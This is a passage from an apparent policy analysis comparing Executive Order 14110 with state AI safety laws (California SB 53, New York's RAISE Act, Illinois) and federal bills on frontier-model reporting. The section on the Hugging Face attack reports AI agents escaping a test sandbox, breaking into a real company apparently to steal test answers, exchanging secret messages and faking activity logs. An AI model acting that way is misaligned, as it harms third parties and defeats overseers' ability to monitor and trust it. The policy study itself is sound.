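California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024, while the order was in force. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", a phrase from the order, if the computation cost more than $100 million. It also defined a computing cluster as machines "transitively connected" by links of over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. The bill almost certainly copied that definition from the order, because the combination is too specific to be a coincidence.

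The bill went far beyond reporting. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and make sure it could shut the model down. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that the bill would also have required companies to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, and to undergo a yearly outside audit. For a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to the public, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalty would have been $10 million.

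OpenAI and other large technology companies opposed California's SB 1047. Eight of the state's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were hypothetical. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill's requirements did not depend on whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

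Critics had made Newsom's first objection, that a threshold can miss dangerous models, against the order too. It was probably not his decisive reason for vetoing SB 1047, because a year later he signed a law with the same threshold. But the objection is stronger against SB 1047 than against a disclosure law. A dangerous model below the threshold goes unreported under a disclosure law, while under SB 1047 it would have been exempt from a set of safety requirements.

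### Who SB 53 covers

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a foundation model as a model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, according to AGORA's online copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

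The state definition drops three of the five requirements in section 3(k) of the order: self-supervision, a minimum number of parameters and high performance at dangerous tasks. A developer can therefore use its computing records and the model's design to determine whether the model is covered, without testing for dangerous abilities. The definition still requires generality, which should exclude a weather-forecasting model. BIS's proposed rule would have covered such a model if its training used enough computing power.

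California also counts the computing power used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications toward the total, along with the original training run. A model that passes 10^26 operations only when this later training is included is therefore a frontier model. BIS's proposed rule had left such cases unclear.

The term "frontier developer" covers only a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computation to pass the threshold, so a company that lightly adapts someone else's model does not qualify. The developer must also have at least started training, whereas the order required reports even from companies that only intended to develop such a model.

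Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose gross revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. This threshold excludes university laboratories and small firms, as well as a start-up that has raised billions of dollars from investors and trained a very large model but sold almost nothing.

### How SB 53 treats danger

SB 53 removed danger from the definition of a model and put it into the duties. Large developers have to explain how they assess "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model does one of the following:

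- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

California's list resembles the order's three examples of dangerous performance, but its boundaries differ. The order's cyber example included a model that finds and exploits flaws for a human attacker, while California's covers only a model that acts largely alone. The order's example of evading human control applied only if the model used deception or obfuscation, a condition that California's list omits.

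California also added a standard of comparison, which the order lacked. Under California's standard, information does not count towards catastrophic risk if people can get it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore point to a chemistry textbook, but not to a rival's chatbot. NTIA's test of marginal risk would have allowed comparison with a rival's model if people could already download it. California's version is better at catching danger that builds up over many releases, because a developer cannot excuse its model's dangerous answer by showing that an earlier model gave the same one.

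### Where the influence is documented

The statute's findings credit a policy working group convened by Newsom and do not mention Biden's order. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a press release from July 2025, also says that the new provisions draw on the group's recommendations. The link to the order is inferred from similarities between the texts. SB 53 uses the order's figure and its phrase "integer or floating-point operations", which most likely came through SB 1047, a bill with the same sponsor. The list of dangers is weaker evidence of a link, because the July 2023 commitments and the companies' own safety policies covered similar ground.

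### What developers must publish

A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds the company uses to identify dangerous capabilities, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights, its response to incidents, and the risks of using its models internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

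The law sets no standard for what the framework should contain. A September 2025 analysis for the California Assembly describes the duty as explaining whether and how a company assesses and reduces these risks. But the company must comply with its own framework, so a promise in it becomes legally binding. Section 4.2 of the order had no such requirement, so a developer could have told BIS that it guarded its weights in a certain way, then stopped, without breaking the order until its next report was due.

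This arrangement gives a company a reason to promise little. Birch, the imaginary developer that tested its chatbot only for accuracy and politeness, could publish a framework with few commitments and keep them all. But the framework, unlike Birch's report to BIS, would be public, so customers, journalists and rivals could compare it with Alder's.

Every frontier developer, large or not, must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report contains little more than the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card that contains this information is enough. The duty applies only once a developer makes a model available for third parties to use, so unlike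 item C of the order, it does not cover a model the company keeps for itself.

Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted text for five years, but they do not have to send that text to the state. California may therefore know less than BIS would have known about how a developer protects its model weights.

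### What developers must tell the state

The part of SB 53 closest to the federal reports covers developers' internal use of their own models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates in writing, a large frontier developer must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use. BIS had also proposed quarterly reports, but on a fixed timetable and with follow-up questions, which SB 53 does not expressly authorize the California office to ask.

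Because the duty covers "any assessment", a company that has made none may have nothing to send. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that such rules reward companies for assessing less unless the law also sets minimum requirements. The order's rule on red-team results had the same weakness. SB 53 reduces this weakness somewhat because a company's published framework must describe how it assesses internal use, and the company must follow that framework.

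Incident reports have no counterpart in section 4.2. All frontier developers must tell the Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of incident count:

1. someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury;
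2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. a developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury;
4. outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

A developer that discovers that its weights were stolen therefore does not have to report the theft under the first category unless somebody is hurt. Under BIS's proposed rule, officials could have learned of the theft from the developer's answers about who possessed the weights, though they might have waited ten weeks to do so.

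The statute exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports from California's public records law. By naming the types of record, it avoids the doubt about whether section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act qualifies as grounds for withholding records under the federal Freedom of Information Act. It also expressly lets officials share incident and employee reports with the Governor, the legislature and the federal government. That provision does not cover internal-use summaries, although they are the reports most likely to interest a national security agency. Arnold and Llerena call such limits confusing, since the federal government usually takes the lead on national security.

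### Whistleblowers and penalties

Several commenters had asked BIS for a confidential channel for developers' employees. SB 53 bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The protection covers reports to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

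SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester qualifies, but an engineer who comes across a falsified test result while working on something else may not. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place, would still protect the engineer.

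Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, and only from large developers. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. A smaller frontier developer that failed to report an incident would break the law, but the act sets no civil penalty for it.

The final law was weaker than some drafts. As of July 2025, the bill would have required yearly outside audits starting in 2030, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

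### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, that version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December but objected that it lacked "adequate specificity", and the legislature agreed to changes. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments aligned the act with California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that they replaced the cost test with California's two tiers of developer.

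Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Developers will have to file disclosures, publish risk-management documents and report safety incidents, according to Davis Polk, another law firm. They will have 72 hours to report an incident, a fifth of the time California allows.

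The amended act also gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, so the department could ask for more detail without waiting for the legislature. California's Office of Emergency Services has no such general power under SB 53. New York's arrangement is closer to the federal scheme, in which the order set the subjects and BIS wrote the questions.

### Illinois and its audits

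Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as modelled in significant part on the California and New York laws. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its duties on safety frameworks and audits begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

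The Illinois law's main addition is a yearly audit of each large developer by an independent third party. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this a significant step beyond the other two state laws. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflict of interest. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted report, and send them to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. Wilson Sonsini notes that auditors can see unredacted versions of what the developer has published.

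An auditor could therefore check a company's description of its security, which California's officials would see only in redacted form and BIS would have had to take largely on trust. But the audit mainly tests whether the company has followed its own framework, so it will not strengthen a weak one.

California passed two AI audit laws in 2026, AB 1405 and SB 813. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes them as a state-recognised auditing framework that includes independent verification organisations, similar to frameworks in Connecticut and Virginia.

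### The order and the state laws compared

Illinois's duties largely match those of California and New York, apart from the audit, so the table compares the order with only those two states' laws.

| | Executive Order 14110 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 30 October 2023 to 20 January 2025 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Who is covered | Companies developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models, chiefly above 10^26 operations, and owners of large clusters | Developers of foundation models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million | The same two tiers as California |
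| What they report | Training plans, ownership and security of weights, red-team results, clusters | Safety framework, a report on each released model, risks of internal use, incidents | Company disclosures, safety framework, incidents |
| To whom | Commerce Department | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | The public and the Department of Financial Services |
| Public or secret | Secret | Framework and model reports public, with redactions; internal-use summaries and incident reports secret | Framework public |
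| Deadline | Quarterly, under the proposed rule | 15 days for an incident, or 24 hours if lives are in danger; internal use normally every three months | 72 hours for an incident |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000, a year in prison, or both | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

California's law has no equivalent of the order's reporting duty for owners of large computing clusters or its lower computing-power threshold for biological models. It requires developers to publish information when they release a model, rather than notify federal officials in advance. Publication helps outside researchers but comes too late to help the government prepare for the release.

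### The Hugging Face attack

California's incident rule faced its first serious test in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well two models, one of them unreleased, could hack in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. Agents running on the models found a previously unknown flaw, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-weight models, apparently to steal the answers to OpenAI's test. Mission Local reported that 700 agents joined the attack. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing.

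OpenAI disclosed its role voluntarily on 21 July. Arnold and Llerena explain why the law arguably did not require it to, and would not have done so in New York or Illinois either, since all three states define a critical safety incident identically. Nobody died or suffered injury, and the damage was far below $1 billion, which leaves only the category on deception. For that one, a report is due only if all of these are true:

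- The models deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. In July, public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.
- This happened outside a test designed to provoke it. The test was meant to measure hacking, but apparently not escape or an attack on a real company, so this condition was arguably met.
- The incident showed materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think this the hardest to satisfy, because the attack was a long way from mass injury or $1 billion in damage.

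On 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold". In late August, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research reported on the attack after an investigation OpenAI allowed. Mission Local writes that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This stronger evidence of deception makes the first condition much easier to meet, but the third is still in doubt.

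California's incident rule is circular in much the same way as the order's definition. Officials often cannot tell whether an incident shows increased risk until they have the details that the report is supposed to supply. The order avoided its version of this problem by using computation as a trigger for reporting, but California's rule has no similarly measurable trigger.

The federal scheme might have worked better in this case, although more slowly. Its interim rule covered the results of red-team tests on software vulnerabilities, including tests of unreleased models. If either model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, OpenAI would probably have had to report the results of the hacking test, and it would have been hard to describe them honestly without mentioning the escape.

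Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He may be right, because the bill's definition of an incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request and did not require injury or deception. But an incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument about the third condition.

On 21 August, ten days before the legislative session ended, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). The company suggested covering conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face attack without requiring anyone to judge catastrophic risk. In November, *Trust but Verify*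 (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) still listed sufficient reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to secure.

### Compliance and enforcement in 2026

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first public accusation under the law. It claimed that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026). In September the group made a second allegation, that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing promised risk assessments, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

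Neither allegation establishes a violation, but they illustrate an advantage of public frameworks, which let outside groups compare a company's promises with its conduct. Nobody could have done that with the answers to BIS's 2024 survey. Officials seem to have had less success with the confidential part of the law. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

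California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026) reports that he sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November.

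The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. It also says OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Attorney General Bonta accuses the company of answering his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. If the complaint is accurate, the state learned of these incidents by investigating after the attack, and a broader reporting duty could have revealed many of them earlier.

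### The December 2025 order against state AI laws

President Trump signed an executive order on a national AI policy on 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The order directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could also lose some federal broadband money under the order.

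The order cannot cancel a state law by itself. A court can strike down a state law that conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution, but Congress has passed no general statute on frontier models for SB 53 to conflict with. The government could argue that the law burdens trade between states. That argument became harder in 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to California's ban on pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though most of the cost fell on farmers in other states.

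A First Amendment challenge may be more promising, because the court in *X Corp. v. Bonta* ruled against parts of California's reporting law for social media companies. SB 53 is more open to this objection than BIS's confidential questions were, because it requires developers to explain publicly how they judge and handle catastrophic risk. The parts that require facts, such as a release date or an incident, should be safer.

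SB 53 also allows California's Office of Emergency Services to let developers comply with a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's, if the federal rule is at least as strict. Biden's reporting scheme would not have qualified, because it did not require developers to report incidents. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, and must align them with any federal definition that is consistent with the law's purposes.

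The three frontier laws have become more alike since Trump complained in his order of "50 discordant" state standards. Newsom had called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York rewrote its law to match. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the result a de facto national standard because developers will offer the same models across the country. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, Dougherty (2026) reports. OpenAI calls this approach "reverse federalism" and expects the states' common rules to become national ones eventually. Congress could set national rules sooner by overriding the state laws with its own statute, as some members have proposed.

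## What bills in Congress took from the federal reporting model

Since Trump revoked Biden's order, members of Congress have introduced bills that would make reporting mandatory again. If one became law, a later President could not revoke it without Congress. None had become law by early December 2026.

The order first required companies to report what they planned to train. The main bills would instead require them to explain how they manage risks and to report what has gone wrong, and several would let officials stop a model.

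### Compulsory tests at the Energy Department

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing in 2023, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) in September 2025. It covers developers of AI systems trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The bill uses the same figure and wording as the order for this threshold, but omits section 3(k)'s requirements on parameters and dangerous performance.

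These developers would have to join an Energy Department testing programme. The programme would include red-teaming and third-party evaluations and give developers feedback, according to Briefly's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*. Officials could ask for a system's code, training data and weights. Nobody could deploy a covered system without complying, and the penalty would be at least $1 million a day.

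Under the bill, Birch, the imaginary company that never tested its chatbot for dangers, would have to take part in the government's tests. The order required a developer to describe how it guarded its model's weights. The bill would let the Energy Department demand a copy of them, which is riskier because it would give thieves another target.

A developer would have to take part in the tests but would not have to pass them, so the bill does not create a licensing system. But according to the text on congress.wiki, the department must use the results in a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on certification and licensing. The plan must also cover risks such as self-replication and scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer's wishes.

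### Seven days to report a danger

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote a bill much closer to a pure reporting duty. He introduced it on 25 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). His bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has no computation threshold. The Commerce Secretary would have 180 days to set "capability or other thresholds" and designate the models and developers that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. A company that fine-tunes another developer's model would be covered if the fine-tuning takes the model over a threshold.

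A developer would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department once it knows or reasonably believes that:

- a covered model has tried to evade oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access;
- someone has stolen the weights or had a credible chance of doing so, or the model has tried to copy them out itself;
- the model could materially help with serious cyberattacks;
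- it could help people make or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons who otherwise could not;
- it has shown, without prompting, that it can greatly speed up AI research, with serious implications for security or public safety;
- one of these dangers nearly caused serious harm, and something other than the developer's safeguards prevented it.

The abilities on this list resemble the order's examples of dangerous performance. In section 3(k), those examples helped decide whether a model counted as a dual-use foundation model, whereas here discovering one of the abilities triggers a report. Under this requirement, Anthropic would have had to report within a week of learning that Mythos Preview could write working exploits. Under the order, officials would probably have learned of this main danger later, although they would have heard about the model itself sooner.

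That depends on how the Secretary designates models. If the regulations name individual models, a new one would not be covered when its developer discovered the danger. If they cover any model above a capability threshold, the bill has the same circularity as section 3(k). A computation threshold would avoid both problems, and the words "or other thresholds" would allow the Secretary to use one.

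The bill does not require any tests, so a company like Birch might never learn anything it had to report. It also exempts behaviour that a developer's test was designed to provoke, as long as customers are not using the model and the behaviour does not suggest that the model would act the same way in use. The exemption would probably not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had apparently not designed its test to provoke an escape. If the Secretary had designated the models, OpenAI would have had a week to report the attack.

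### Secrecy and the use of reports

Moran's bill settles whether Exemption 3 of the Freedom of Information Act applies, which section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act leaves open. Secrecy laws enacted since 2009 must cite the exemption to qualify for it, and the bill does. It also overrides state and local disclosure laws.

Unlike section 705(d), it also limits how the government may use a report. Nobody could use the report as evidence against the developer, and no government could rely on its contents to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action. The Commerce Department could share reports with intelligence and law enforcement agencies, but the same limits would apply to those agencies. Prosecutors who obtained the same facts independently could still use them.

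These protections would make it easier for a company to admit a mistake. But one very broad exception would let any agency use a report to respond to a risk to national security or public safety. So a developer that reported a jailbreak might still receive an export letter like the one Anthropic received in June 2026.

The Secretary would have 48 hours to tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs about a report of imminent or continuing serious harm. A company that broke the reporting rules could face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day, 200 times the maximum fine in the Defense Production Act. Officials could also inspect records, issue subpoenas and require "corrective action", which probably means correcting the company's reporting, since the only example is producing missing records. The bill does not give officials the power to halt a model.

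### The Great American AI Act draft

Three weeks before Moran introduced his bill, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much broader discussion draft. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) dates the draft to 4 June and says it would give CAISI, the government's testing centre, a statutory basis. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists the draft's requirements for advanced models as transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent verification. The draft defined large developers as those with more than $500 million in revenue, the same threshold as in California's SB 53, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026).

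The draft would also have blocked state AI laws for three years, and most of the criticism was about that clause. Carson, of the advocacy group ARI, said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that the draft turned a floor for state legislation into "a federal ceiling". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed its effect on state laws.

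### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Obernolte introduced the part on advanced models as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill had five original cosponsors, including Trahan. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) takes its definition of a foundation model almost word for word from SB 53 and keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, which includes operations used for later fine-tuning. A company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training such a model. Its further duties depend on the revenue of the company and its affiliates and their spending on AI development over the previous three years.

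| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | A public report on each model it releases; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | A public safety framework, yearly audit, registration and quarterly summaries of risk from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

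The spending test covers some companies that California's SB 53 does not. A start-up that had spent $2 billion on AI and sold $60 million worth of services in three years would count as large under this bill but not under SB 53. If it had sold only $40 million worth, it would have no added duties under either.

The bill therefore regulates developers more than models, but a company that kept every model below the threshold would not count as a developer and would have no duties, however much it spent. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them. It could therefore respond if cheaper computation pushed a growing number of harmless models above the thresholds, but not if developers learned to make dangerous models with less computation, for example by distillation.

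### Public frameworks and incident reports

BIS would have kept developers' reports secret, whereas the FRONTIER Act would make much of the information public. A large developer would have to publish its framework and follow it. Unlike the order and SB 53, the bill would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set minimum requirements for what frameworks contain, so a company could not comply by publishing only vague promises.

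Developers could redact trade secrets and security details from the public version, but they would have to send the Under Secretary the full text. California does not require them to submit the full text. Officials could therefore read how a developer protects its weights, much as they could under the order. An independent auditor would check every year whether each developer had followed its framework.

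The bill's list of critical safety incidents follows SB 53's, except that a theft of weights or loss of control would count even if it caused no death or injury. A developer would have to report a theft within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. The attack on Hugging Face would very likely have counted as a loss of control, although the bill does not define that phrase.

The bill exempts verifiers' assessments from the Freedom of Information Act but has no such clause for incident reports. The Act's Exemption 4, which covers confidential commercial information, would probably still protect much of the incident reports' content, and the bill requires the Under Secretary to limit access to staff who need to know. State Attorneys General could opt in to receive incident reports, an option they never had with BIS's reports.

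A large developer would also have to register every year, pay a fee and name its main owners. The penalty for operating a frontier model without registering would be $10,000 a day. Registration resembles a licence, but the Under Secretary does not approve or reject companies, so any company that files correctly and pays can keep operating. The bill also leaves out the draft's protection for whistleblowers. An employee could report an incident confidentially, like any member of the public, but would have no new remedy if dismissed.

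### Licensed verifiers

The audit checks whether a company keeps its promises, while the licensed verifier would judge whether those promises are good enough. The Under Secretary would license verifiers after finding them independent of the AI industry. At least every six months, a verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time and recommend corrections. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier another seven to say whether the response was adequate.

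The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage:

$1 trillion ÷ 1,000 = $1 billion of expected damage

If the developer forecasts $50 billion in benefits, the model easily passes under that calculation, although nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe or the benefits well. The damage would also fall largely on people who never chose the risk. A verifier could reasonably give catastrophes more weight, but the bill does not require it.

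The listed penalties apply to a developer that fails to answer a recommendation, but not to one that answers and declines to follow it. The Under Secretary might still be able to require action, because the bill mentions rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action". Victims of a disaster could sue verifiers only over wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, so verifiers' main reason to be careful would be the threat of losing their licence.

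### The power to stop a model

If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary could also act without a referral.

Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on Cedar, the imaginary developer with one large training run, on 1 March. Cedar has until 11 March to request a hearing. If it makes the request on that last day, the Secretary must decide by 10 April. The provisional order lapses on 15 April unless a final order replaces it. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a new finding based on the facts at the time. A federal court in Washington could review the final order, but until then courts could review the provisional one only on constitutional grounds. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million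 a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for ten years.

These rules cover most of what Anthropic found missing from the letter it received in June 2026. The government would have to give its reasons, name the conditions for lifting the order and show its evidence at the hearing. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials who preferred to send an export letter could still argue that they were acting on a lesser danger.

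An emergency order would cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models distilled from it, meaning those trained largely on its outputs. The 2023 threshold could not cover distilled models. But an emergency order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and others who knowingly act with them, so a rival that distilled the model on its own could continue.

### The autumn proposals and the effect on state laws

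In return for these federal duties, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets of this clause. The clause covers fewer subjects than the one in the June draft, but it has no expiry date.

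Meanwhile, senators negotiating their own bill debated letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The order had let officials ask what safety measures a company took, but it set no standard for judging the answer. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the Senate draft would also have overridden state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models.

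On 16 September, a coalition organised with Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged senators to require binding government standards and independent audits while preserving states' power to go further. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, expected a bill within days, but the bipartisan talks stalled. By 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not introduce a bill before the November election.

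After the election, the proposals regulated companies more strictly and restricted states less. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, establish civil penalties, and create an emergency power to stop dangerous models. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws. The sponsors published draft text on 2 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service.

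Hashim and colleagues compare this draft with two other proposals that were before Congress in early December:

- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone uses them, including the company's own staff. Models would have to meet government safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which makes it a true licensing bill.
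- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act keeps independent verifiers and the power to block models, but sets no binding federal safety standards. It no longer overrides stronger state laws.

Trahan's change removed the main objection to the July bill but may have lost her the support of its sponsor, Obernolte. He had not formally joined the new version, though Trahan said they were still talking. The SAFE AI Act was then the only one of the three bills with backers from both parties, and Maloy was its only Republican backer. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when every unfinished bill lapses and its supporters have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control Congress, but a Republican President can still veto what they pass.

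### What became of the order's three items

The table compares the order's three reporting items with their counterparts in the three bills that set out detailed duties before the autumn.

| | Training plans | Model weights | Red-team results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Notice of current and planned training | Who owns them, who has copies and how the company protects them | Results of relevant tests |
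| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Details of training on request, but no routine advance notice | The weights themselves on request | Tests in a government programme |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Nothing | Thefts and credible attempts | Dangerous findings only |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Nothing | Protection of the weights, and the company's main owners | Assessments of catastrophic risk and their results |

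All three bills keep part of the third item, but none makes announcing a planned training run a regular duty, as the first item did. They also don't require developers to report who holds copies of the weights, so officials might not learn that a foreign data centre had one. Owners of large computing clusters would not have to report them either. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill comes closest to such a requirement, because the Energy Department's plan would have to include proposals for continuous monitoring of AI hardware.

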